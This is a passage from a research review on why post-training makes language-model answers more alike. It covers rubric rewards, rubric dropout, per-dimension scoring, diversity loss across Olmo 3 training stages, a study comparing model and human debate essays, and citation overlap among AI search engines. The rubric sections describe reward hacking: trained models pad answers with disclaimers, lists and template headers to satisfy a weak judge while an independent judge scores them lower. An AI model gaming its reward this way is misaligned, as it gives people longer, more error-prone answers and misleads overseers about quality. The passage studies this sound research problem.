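The rubrics are a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% went to criteria rewarding the absence of errors or other faults. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it might mislead.

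The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training. For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more incorrect ones. The proportion of incorrect claims was essentially unrelated to the number of presence criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims, although these are correlations from a single training run.

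Some kinds of criteria improved much more than others:

| What the criterion requires | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific assertion | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A style or tone | 54.2% | 59.9% |

The model doesn't have the rubric when it answers, so it can most easily learn what many rubrics have in common. Advice to consult a doctor, for example, will satisfy a criterion on far more medical questions than a fact about blood plasma in pregnancy will. Style improved least, but it also started from the highest level.

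Another result suggests that the model mostly learned to predict what rubrics contain. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the original medical model the rubric along with the question, the panel scored its answers 0.75 out of 1. Without the rubric, the score was 0.25, and training with the weak judge never raised it above 0.38. The original model could already write most of what the rubrics required, but it needed the rubric to select what to include.

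Two research agents that learn to guess the same kind of rubric may come to add the same material. Even so, the minimum overlap that the rubric sets can fall as answers grow longer, even if they share more required points. If two answers grow from 20 points with 8 required ones to 50 points with 13 required ones, the minimum falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The actual overlap will be much higher if both agents fill the other 37 points with the same disclaimers and background. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure how much answers resembled one another, so their study can't show whether training made them more alike.

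### Rubric Dropout

Some RubricHub criteria require specific text. One rubric, for a question about an elbow injury in children, requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", at least two uses each of two synonymous medical terms, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Any two models that fully satisfy this rubric will share that heading and those terms, even if different developers trained them.

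*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple way to reduce the reward for tricks that exploit a rubric. At each training step, a program ignores a new random part of the rubric when it calculates the reward. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns no reward on the steps that leave this criterion out.

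The mathematics shows why this should affect narrow tricks more than broad improvements. For one answer, let $\delta_k$ be its mark on criterion *k* minus the average mark of its group, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. The answer's lead over the group is $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability *f*, the lead on the remaining criteria, $\tilde u$, has

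$$\mathrm{E}[\tilde u] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Two answers can have the same total lead when one leads on a single criterion of weight 4 and the other leads on four criteria of weight 1, with the same $\delta$ on each. The average reward signal is the same for both, but its variance is four times as large for the first. Training progresses more slowly in a direction where the signal is noisy. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

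In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger, independent judge on separate benchmarks. With the full rubric, the largest model's score on scholarly questions peaked at 67.5% according to the stronger judge, then fell to about 46% by step 600. At that point the training judge still gave credit for 89.5% of the criteria. Ignoring half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%.

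The difference was greatest on the more analytical criteria. At step 600, the model trained with dropout met 55.9% of the criteria that required a comparison, while the model trained on the full rubric met 41.9%. For criteria that required an example, the figures were 63.4% and 59.5%.

In medicine the benefit is less certain. The middle-sized model scored 26.2% with half the criteria dropped and 23.2% without dropout, but a second run of the same dropout setting scored 23.1%. Most other settings had a single run, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. A variant called Block Dropout drops criteria with similar wording together, so that a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion doesn't keep rewarding the same trick. It gained another 0.8 to 2.8 points in the published comparisons.

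Yang and colleagues also measured variety under a rubric reward, though in a limited way. Late in training, the full-rubric model's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, averaged 0.295 on science questions, compared with 0.347 with dropout and 0.356 with Block Dropout. This fits the idea that a fixed rubric leads to templates. But entropy measures variety in one model's word choice, and a model can vary its words while repeating its framing.

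Dropout probably does little to make different developers' agents diverge. As the formula shows, the average reward signal points in the same direction as under the full rubric. Two developers who apply dropout to the same rubrics still reward the same content, only less predictably.

### Scoring each dimension separately

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) offers a different fix, aimed at the imbalance between criteria. It sorts a rubric's criteria into dimensions, which for chat are instruction-following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During ordinary rubric training on chat questions, the total score kept rising while the conciseness score fell steadily. Content criteria were more numerous and carried more weight, so the model could lose points on conciseness and still raise its total.

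Their method compares the answers within each dimension first, then gives every dimension equal weight. Suppose coverage carries 80% of a rubric's weight, and accuracy and brevity carry 10% each. Answer A scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on the three, and answer B scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The weighted totals are 0.78 for A and 0.72 for B, so ordinary training favours A. If these are the only two answers, the new method gives +1 to the better and −1 to the worse in each dimension. A averages −1/3 and B +1/3, so training favours B.

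Xia and colleagues compared this with dropout on Qwen3-4B. The scores are averages over the last third of training:

| Reward | Chat (Arena-Hard) | Scholarly questions (ResearchQA) | Medicine (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.8 | 60.7 | 34.6 |
| Whole rubric | 67.4 | 79.6 | 53.8 |
| Rubric with 30% dropout | 68.7 | 81.8 | 55.5 |
| Rubric with 50% dropout | 69.5 | 81.4 | 55.3 |
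| Each dimension separately | 72.5 | 83.2 | 55.7 |

The gain over dropout was clear in chat and small in medicine, where the dimensions were already more evenly weighted. Answers to chat questions were also about 13% shorter at the end of training than after training with the whole rubric. A plain average of the dimension scores did worse than the original rubric, scoring 64.8 on chat, because dimensions whose scores varied more dominated the total.

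These results show that a rubric reward doesn't have to produce bloated answers, and that developers can weaken some of its side effects without writing new criteria. Xia and colleagues didn't measure whether balanced scoring also preserves variety. It could allow more kinds of answer to score well, or it could lead every agent to balance the same five dimensions in the same way.

### Variety at each stage of training

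Researchers suspected that post-training reduced variety well before rubric rewards became common. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made answers more alike, both for the same input and across different inputs. Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint from every training stage, which allows a more detailed analysis.

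Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the model, each with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks. Each version answered every question 16 times, and the researchers measured the average embedding distance between those answers. All versions descend from the same base model, along three routes:

- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
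- Instruct answers directly. Its fine-tuning used about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources, including several GPT models.
- RL-Zero skips fine-tuning and preference training. Its six versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. Of the 15 tasks, PRISM, a set of questions about contested topics, is the most similar to asking whether a city should charge drivers.

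| Route and task | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | – | – | −7% | 93% |
| Think, PRISM | −75% | −3% | +1% | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65% | −11% | −1% | 22% |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | – | – | −5% | 95% |

Fine-tuning accounts for the entire net loss of variety in Think and for more than half of it in Instruct. Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned version rather than the base model. That version had only 38% of the original variety left, and Instruct's fine-tuning raised this to 62%. New examples from more sources thus restored some of the variety that examples from two teachers had removed, though retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own.

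Preference training then removed much of the variety that Instruct had regained, and both routes ended at similar levels. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data mix determines when and how sharply variety falls, but not its final level. If they are right, adding more teachers may only postpone the loss unless developers also change the later training stages.

### How much of the loss was wrong answers?

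Part of this loss was just the removal of errors, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers alone, on six tasks with checkable answers.

The kind of variety lost differed between two tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in Instruct. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, so most of the narrowing affected correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the distance among all answers fell from 0.411 to 0.093, but among correct answers it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091, so nearly all of the lost variety consisted of programs that didn't work.

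The calculation needs at least two correct answers to a question. The base model rarely solves hard programming problems, so its figure rests mainly on easier ones. A bigger limitation is that the method can't be applied to tasks like PRISM, which have no answer key. Variety on PRISM fell by 78% on both routes, and it's impossible to tell from the distances alone how much of what was lost was nonsense and how much was defensible opinion. Model judges preferred the trained versions' answers to the base model's in more than 90% of comparisons, so at least some of the lost answers were probably poor.

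Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written-out reasoning causes the sameness. They made the Think models answer directly and report that this didn't restore variety. Summaries of online posts were an exception in their detailed results. The distance between answers doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries got worse, with a judge preferring them to the reference summaries in 12.5% of cases, down from 38.2%.

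### Teachers or rewards?

The table seems to suggest that imitation causes most of the narrowing and reinforcement learning hardly any. But reinforcement learning alone changed the model much less, so RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence for this than it appears. On school mathematics, the six RL-Zero versions got 50% to 61% of answers right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and more than 90% for Think. RL-Zero's stories were also about as good as the base model's, and a reward that hardly changes a model's stories can't be expected to narrow them.

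Where reinforcement learning did change behaviour, variety sometimes fell sharply. On everyday instructions, three of the six RL-Zero versions lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's variety. One of those three also improved the most on that task, according to a judge.

The type of reward also limits what Olmo 3 can show about research agents. Its reinforcement learning relied mainly on checkable results, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. Scoring a report with a rubric depends on a judge's opinion of quality, which makes it more like preference training. Instruct's preference data included pairs of answers that a GPT model had judged, and this stage removed 23% of the base model's variety. A shared judge could therefore reduce variety more than the small effects of reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 suggest.

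Even so, the Olmo 3 results strengthen the case that shared teachers matter at least as much as shared rewards. Olmo 3 lost most of its variety at the stage that corresponds to DR Tulu's imitation of GPT-5. An example answer supplies all of an answer's content, including the framing, the order of the argument and what to leave out, whereas a rubric fixes only some of it.

This inference extends a finding about variety within a model to similarity between models, which Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure. Two agents could each settle on a single framing and still differ from each other. A shared teacher makes this less likely, because both agents narrow towards the same examples.

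A fairly small experiment could separate the teacher's influence from that of the rubrics. Researchers would train four agents from one base model, one for each combination of two teachers and two sets of rubrics, and give all four the same questions. If agents with the same teacher but different rubrics wrote more similar reports than agents with the same rubrics but different teachers, the teacher would be the stronger influence. Researchers should compare framing, sources and conclusions as well as wording, and they would need several runs of each agent, because Yang and colleagues' repeated runs show how much chance alone can change the result.

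## Public debates answered by human writers and by language models

The Olmo 3 experiment measured how much variety a single model loses. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined whether models from different makers converge, comparing answers from several models and several people to the same contested questions. The questions came from two American publications that invite a group of writers to respond to each one. The models wrote without searching the web, so they weren't research agents, but many of the questions are ones a policy analyst might face, such as whether to rebuild coastal properties with federal money or restrict access to overcrowded national parks.

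### The debates and the essays

The larger collection comes from Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018. It contains 195 debates with 1,039 human responses, typically about 350 words long. The other comes from the magazine Boston Review and contains 61 forums with 448 responses, typically about 1,150 words long. Kim and colleagues left out debates whose answers change quickly with events.

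They put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7, and collected 23,381 essays under three sets of instructions:

- By default, a model received the question and wrote one essay per request.
- When asked for variety, a model wrote a whole set of essays in a single reply, with instructions to make their positions, arguments and structure as different as possible.
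- When given a position, a model received one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and wrote an essay from that writer's perspective.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted one main argument and several supporting arguments from each essay. It then compared pairs of arguments from the same debate and labelled each pair as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels count as a match. For example, two arguments about sustainable seafood matched because both called for a shift in demand towards less threatened species, although one added regulation and the other criticised eco-labels. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs by hand. They agreed with each other on whether a pair matched in 90% of cases, and the model agreed with each of them in 93%.

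### How the unique rate works

An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group. The share of unique arguments depends on the size of the group, because every additional essay is another chance of a match. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the share that would be unique in a random sample of *m* arguments. If a group has *N* arguments and argument *i* matches $d_i$ of the others, the unique rate is

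$$U_m = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{N-1-d_i}{m-1}}{\binom{N-1}{m-1}}$$

Each fraction is the probability that a sample containing argument *i* contains none of its matches.

Suppose six people write about the congestion charge. Three argue that it would reduce traffic, and the others each make an argument of their own, about air quality, fairness and revenue. Among all six, the unique rate is 3/6, or 50%. Now take samples of three. The arguments about air quality, fairness and revenue are still always unique. An argument about traffic is unique only if both of the other sampled arguments are about something else, which has a probability of $\binom{3}{2}/\binom{5}{2}$, or 0.3. The unique rate is therefore

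$$U_3 = \frac{3 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 0.3}{6} = 0.65$$

The same six essays score 50% or 65% depending on the sample size, *m*, so a fair comparison between people and models has to use the same *m* for both. For main arguments, *m* is five, or the number of human writers if there are fewer than five. The researchers selected one representative main argument from each model's repeated answers, which gave the models' group five arguments.

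### One argument, five times

In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the Boston Review forums the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. In the New York Times debates, 77% of the models' arguments matched an argument that at least one human writer had made.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but give up a pursuit of sterility driven by anxiety and marketing. Two of the nine human writers made much the same argument. Others wrote that the country should teach and enforce hand washing, that ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

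The models also took strong positions less often. In the 97 debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays strongly supported or opposed the proposition, compared with 63.4% of model essays. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, all five models weighed better government services against a threat to democratic accountability. A reader who consulted all five might take this as independent confirmation that these are the two main considerations. Human writers raised the industry's lack of demographic diversity and its lobbying for more work visas, but none of the five representative model arguments mentioned either.

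### What a request for variety recovered

Models can vary their arguments more when users ask for variety. Among the essays that a single model wrote for a debate, 45% of main arguments were unique for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. The figure for people was 61.9%, slightly lower than 65.3% because it counts all the writers in a debate instead of samples of up to five. By this measure, DeepSeek and Gemini were at least as varied as the human writers.

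However, a varied set of arguments can still omit many that people make. Each model's answers included only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments in the New York Times debates, and all five models' answers combined included 73.9%. The combined answers included 98.1% of the arguments that several writers made and 67.8% of those that only one writer made.

The models largely found the same arguments. On average, each human argument was found by 2.45 of the five models, or 49%. If each model had found a random 49% of the arguments, independently of the others, the five together would have found $1 - 0.51^5$, or about 97%. They actually found 73.9%, because some arguments were easy for all the models and others were hard for all of them. Consulting several models therefore adds less variety than it would if they found arguments independently.

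Leaving out an argument that only one person made is only partly a failing of the models, since the other people in the debate left it out too. But the models had many more chances to find it, because together they wrote about 27 essays per debate, while people wrote about five.

Between 40% and 52% of the arguments in each model's varied sets matched nothing that a human writer had said. Kim and colleagues didn't grade these arguments, so some may be valuable and others poor. Different models also sometimes made the same argument that no human writer had made. In the Silicon Valley debate, the request for variety led all five models to agree again, this time that the movement of technology workers into government was a necessary corrective for public services.

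The instructions also had each model write the whole set of essays in one reply, so it could take its earlier essays into account when it wrote the next. When a hundred analysts each ask for one original report, the model can't take the other reports into account, and the analysts may all receive the same argument.

### Supporting arguments and structure

Two writers can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, so Kim and colleagues compared the reasons separately, selecting 16 debates in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. The table shows the percentage of supporting arguments that were unique, both when only equivalent arguments count as matches and when strongly overlapping ones also count.

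| Essays compared | Equivalent only | Strong overlap included |
|---|---|---|
| Different human writers | 94.9 | 41.0 |
| Five models, by default | 60.6 | 9.1 |
| Five models, asked for variety | 81.0 | 22.9 |
| Five models, given the same writer's position | 56.4 | 6.8 |
| One model, given different writers' positions | 72.7 | 18.4 |

The main comparison, 41.0% with 9.1%, depends on the broader definition of a match. Under the narrower definition, the gap is about as wide in percentage points, but most of the models' supporting arguments are unique. The models often made closely related points but seldom identical ones. In the longer Boston Review essays, the figures under the broader definition were 42.2% for people and 16.3% for models.

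When the same model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a main argument, its reasons were still much more alike than those people's own reasons (last row of the table). This result is relevant to proposals to increase variety by giving a model different personas.

People also named a particular case or measure more often, such as Hurricane Sandy or bicycle lanes with a physical barrier. Models more often appealed to unnamed research or to broad principles, such as the independence of crime laboratories from the police. General claims are more likely to overlap, which may explain part of the difference in unique rates. Research agents can look up particular cases, so their reports may be more specific than these essays, but different agents might still choose the same cases.

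Essays that reach opposite conclusions can still give the same reasons. Kim and colleagues compared the supporting arguments of opposing essays in 26 debates that had strong essays on both sides. On average, opposing model essays shared 12.7% of their supporting arguments, and opposing human essays shared 6.5%. In a debate about doping in sport, for example, one model essay argued that testing favours rich athletes who can afford to evade it, while another argued that legal doping would favour rich athletes who can afford better drugs. Counting recommendations would capture the disagreement between these essays but not their shared concern with inequality.

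Structure showed a similar pattern. In the New York Times debates, models followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people, who were more likely to continue with further support. This evidence is weaker, partly because a paragraph's role is hard to label. Two researchers assigned exactly the same roles to only 54.2% of the paragraphs in a test, and the labelling model matched their final labels on 51.3%. Some patterns also reversed between the two collections. People were more likely than models to extend a rebuttal over several paragraphs in the New York Times, but less likely in the Boston Review.

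### Do evaluators prefer common arguments?

If the models that score essays prefer common arguments, training on their scores could make model writing more alike. Kim and colleagues tested six evaluators for this preference. Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM are general reward models, and a third reward model is for creative writing. The MT-Bench judge compares two essays on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The WildBench judge compares them using a checklist of criteria specific to the debate, and is the closest of the six to the rubrics developers use for research agents. A third judge rates essays on 15 aspects of argument quality.

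In 102 debates, the researchers compared essays whose main argument also appeared in another essay with essays whose main argument was unique. They did this separately for essays by people and essays by models that had been free to vary their arguments. In a second test, the evaluators compared 550 pairs of essays, each with one human essay and one default model essay that had equivalent main arguments. They compared the arguments alone and the whole essays. The table gives the percentage of debates in which each preference prevailed.

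| Evaluator | Common over unique, human essays | Common over unique, model essays | Model over human, whole essay | Model over human, argument alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 100.0 | 84.3 |
| ArmoRM | 67.0 | 66.3 | 100.0 | 77.5 |
| MT-Bench judge | 64.3 | 69.4 | 89.3 | 86.9 |
| WildBench judge | 70.3 | 64.0 | 89.5 | – |
| Argument-quality judge | 62.0 | 63.7 | 96.2 | 62.7 |
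| Creative-writing reward model | 59.3* | 61.8 | 50.7* | 55.0* |

\* Not statistically significant.

All six evaluators favoured common arguments in both groups of essays, and 11 of the 12 results were statistically significant. The pattern also appeared when people wrote all the essays, so a preference for model-written prose can't fully explain it. It persisted when the two general reward models scored only a short statement of each argument, which removes most differences in style and structure.

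Five of the six evaluators also preferred the model's essay to a human essay that made the same argument, and the two general reward models did so in every debate. Paraphrasing the human arguments only moderately changed the share of debates in which the models' versions were preferred, which fell from 84% to 78% with Skywork and rose from 78% to 85% with ArmoRM. The creative-writing reward model had no significant preference between human and model essays.

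The six evaluators are not fully independent, because all three judges ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Judges built on other models could behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that judge models vary considerably in how much they prefer unique content.

The preference may also exist because common arguments tend to be better. Many people may make an argument because it is good, and an argument may be unique because it hardly answers the question. The argument-quality judge's preference for common arguments fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because that judge is a model too. The test included no human readers, whose preferences might be less uniform. In a comparison of short stories, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that a judge preferred the story by a reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, while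 human readers preferred it 55.2% of the time.

### Why this is not a training experiment

The evaluator test is the most direct evidence so far on whether rewards favour similar writing. The evaluators score essays that the researchers have classified as common or unique, so the study relates scores directly to how common an essay is. Mahmoud and colleagues studied rubric rewards but did not measure similarity, and Karouzos and colleagues measured variety under mostly checkable rewards.

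It doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on those scores. The effect would depend on how much more reward a common argument earns, and the table only shows how often it wins. In a standard form of reward training, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The ideal outcome of such training is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

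where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of essay *y*, $r(y)$ is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model makes the common argument in 60% of its essays on the congestion charge and rarer arguments in the other 40%. If the common argument earns 0.2β more reward than the others, its share rises to 65%. If it earns 2β more, its share rises to 92%. Both cases are compatible with an evaluator that prefers the common argument every time.

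The effect also depends on the essays the model writes during training. If all eight attempts at a question make the same argument, a preference for that argument doesn't favour any attempt over the others. The reward may then help keep the argument dominant without having made it dominant.

These evaluators also differ from the rewards that research agents receive. DR Tulu's rubrics, for example, include credit for facts found by searching, and a rubric could explicitly reward a neglected argument. A direct test would be to train copies of one agent with different rewards and compare the unique rates of their reports before and after training.

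### Is the human baseline fair?

Editors invited the human writers, presumably in part because they would disagree, so they weren't a random sample of people or of analysts. Nine colleagues at one consultancy would probably produce fewer distinct arguments about cleanliness than the nine writers in the New York Times did. The gap of 62 percentage points is therefore between models and a selected group of writers, and it doesn't predict how much variety an ordinary office would lose by adopting the models.

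Using one representative argument per model also makes the models look more alike. Suppose each of five models makes the same argument in 70% of its essays and a unique one in the other 30%. All five representative arguments would be the same, so the unique rate would be 0%. With a random essay from each model, the expected rate would be $0.3 + 0.7 \cdot 0.3^4$, or about 31%. The published 3.4% describes the models' typical answers, not the range of essays their users would receive.

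The models might also have seen the old debates in training, though this is a smaller concern. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on six Boston Review forums from May 2025 to February 2026. All six were published after Gemini's training cutoff, and some after GPT's or Claude's. The unique rates were 84.0% for people and 35.6% for models, so memory of the original debates is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

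The unique rate doesn't measure an argument's truth or quality. A false argument counts as unique if nobody else makes it.

### The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind*

Many of these questions about baselines had already come up in a dispute over *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In a University of Washington Allen School announcement (2026), Yulia Tsvetkov, one of the researchers, warned of "shared blind spots and correlated errors" in science, medicine and decision support.

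Jiang and colleagues took their requests from about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot. Besides scoring similarity, they mapped 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models in two dimensions. A large group formed around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Some models used identical phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our". On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models.

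Schaeffer and colleagues object that the map discards most of the information in the embeddings. When they reproduced it, the two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. They also had a model label 2,150 of the original project's responses by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. The second group on the map was therefore mostly an illusion, and the responses were even more concentrated on one idea than the map suggested. Time also drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics they tested.

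Their objection to using unrelated answers as a baseline also applies to the count of eight models. If all the answers to a request were interchangeable, the 50 most similar would be a random sample and would come from about 22 of the 25 models. If each model's answers formed a separate group, the 50 might all come from one model. Eight is between the two, and nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people.

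The two teams also disagreed about remedies. Jiang and colleagues had tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing words that is meant to increase variety, and found that 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Jiang's paper concluded from this that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer's team replied that nobody had shown that min-p increases variety, and that the paper hadn't tested simple changes to the prompt. When they tested five alternative wordings, all five increased the spread of the embeddings.

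The gain in the variety of ideas was less clear. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and many more responses couldn't be classified. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious. It describes the two groups as regions of the map and presents training as part of a broader solution that includes sampling methods.

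### Which objections reach the debate study?

The criticism of the map doesn't affect *Argument Collapse*, because the study compares arguments directly and reports results for all 195 debates, using the cleanliness debate only as an illustration.

The objection about baselines is also much weaker here, because people answered the same questions as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues had called a matched set of human answers the most valuable next step. Invited writers may still be too varied a baseline, but the volunteers studied by Davey and colleagues weren't selected as public commentators, and they too gave more varied answers than the models. Their answers were much shorter than the models', but this doesn't explain the difference. When every answer was cut to 500 characters, two answers from the same model shared an average of 27% of their four-character sequences, compared with 13%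 for answers from two people.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that it is circular to have a language model judge how similar other models' answers are, and this objection does apply to the debate study. Gemini 3 Flash, which labelled the arguments, comes from the same family as one of the five writers, and it may overlook distinctions that matter to an expert. The human check on 100 pairs makes large errors unlikely, but the checkers were researchers on the project, not specialists in the subjects debated.

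The debate study supports both sides on prompting. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a prompt can greatly increase measured variety, since Gemini's varied sets had an even higher unique rate than the human writers. But Gemini still missed 45% of the human arguments, so researchers who measured only spread could have wrongly concluded that the prompt had solved the problem.

### One-word answers from 105 models

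Single-word answers can be compared without embeddings, so the dispute about embeddings doesn't apply to them. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and counted exact matches. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with published data on the first examples people think of. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the categories. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of model answers and 36% of human ones. The human data come mainly from American students around 2004, who listed several examples instead of choosing one, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. A more diverse group of people would probably have given more varied answers.

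The census confirms that models from different makers share default choices even when many answers are equally good. It also gives a simple example of how prompting can fail. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, the number of different fruits rose from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian. Naming a tree involves no evidence or reasoning, so the census can't show how similar research reports are.

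## The sources that AI search engines and research agents cite

The models in the debate study wrote from memory. A research agent reads web pages before it writes, and agents that read different pages could produce different reports even if their language models have similar tendencies. Most measurements of cited sources so far cover AI search engines, which answer a question with a short text and a few links, but some cover research agents.

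### Four engines with almost no pages in common

In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared the pages that ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and Copilot cited for the same 15 prompts on 6 June 2026. The average Jaccard overlap between two engines' lists was just under 0.008, and 85% of the pairs of lists had no page in common. Even on the prompt with the most agreement, the average was only 0.028, about the same as two lists of 18 pages each with one page in common. Comparing whole websites instead of single pages raises the overall average to only 0.027.

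Tannenbaum founded Aiso Boost, which develops software for measuring and improving a client's visibility in AI search. The prompts came from the company's monitoring benchmark, and all 15 were commercial questions about such software. The company has an interest in the result, because clients have more reason to monitor every engine if no engine can substitute for another. Tannenbaum discloses this conflict but hasn't released the full list of citations.

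The subject of Tannenbaum's prompts probably lowered the overlap. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google's ordinary results with the sources used by Gemini and by AI Overviews, Google's AI summaries of search results. On average, 18% of the sources returned by either AI Overviews or ordinary search appeared in both. The overlap was lowest for queries about products and services, the type closest to Tannenbaum's prompts.

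Tannenbaum also compares the overlap with chance. If the engines had drawn their pages at random from all the pages that the four cited for a prompt, the average overlap would have been about 0.127, far above the actual figure. However, this baseline is too high. Suppose four engines each pick ten pages at random from a million. They will almost certainly pick 40 different pages. The baseline is calculated as if they had chosen from those 40 pages alone, in which case each pair would share 2.5 pages on average, even though the engines chose at random from the full million.

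For three of the engines, each engine's lists from 5 and 6 June had an average overlap of 0.33, about 42 times the overlap between different engines. Random variation between runs therefore explains only part of the difference between engines.

Research agents from different companies also cite mostly different sources, though the evidence comes from a single prompt. Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, asked the research agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for research articles on splitting a language model's task into smaller steps. They ran the prompt three times on each agent. The nine reports cited 157 different papers. Only one company's agent cited 136 of them, and three appeared in every report.

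The overlap between the agents' combined lists, calculated from the published totals, is 0.16 for ChatGPT and Claude, 0.10 for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 0.09 for Claude and Gemini. These figures are low, but each is more than ten times the average in Tannenbaum's comparison. One likely reason is that far fewer research papers than web pages could answer the question.

### Popular websites and a long tail

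AI search engines can cite different pages for each question and still rely heavily on a few websites overall. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, drawn from two collections of real queries to AI systems. The answers cited 26,266 different pages from 7,675 domains. About 16% of the pages whose text the researchers could extract appeared to be AI-written.

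The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if every domain receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single domain receives nearly all of them. The index was 0.68 for the four engines together and ranged from 0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of domains received only one citation. Government websites in the top 25 received about 8% of all citations, and Wikipedia received about 4%. The share of government sites might be lower in a worldwide sample, because Allaham and Diakopoulos removed questions that weren't relevant to the United States.

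Ordinary search results are at least as concentrated in a few domains as the sources that AI engines cite. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries on six AI engines and compared the cited sources with the first page of results from Google and Bing. All six AI engines had a lower Gini index than either search engine, although only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both. Of all the domains in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) also found little overlap between the domains that AI engines cite and those in Google's top ten results.

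The AI engines still gave each user fewer pages, citing 4.3 per answer on average while the search engines returned 10.3. These shorter lists may partly explain the AI engines' lower Gini index. The index tends to rise with the number of citations, because popular domains keep gaining citations while many new domains enter with just one. The same effect may explain why ChatGPT, which cited the most pages per answer in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, also had the highest index.

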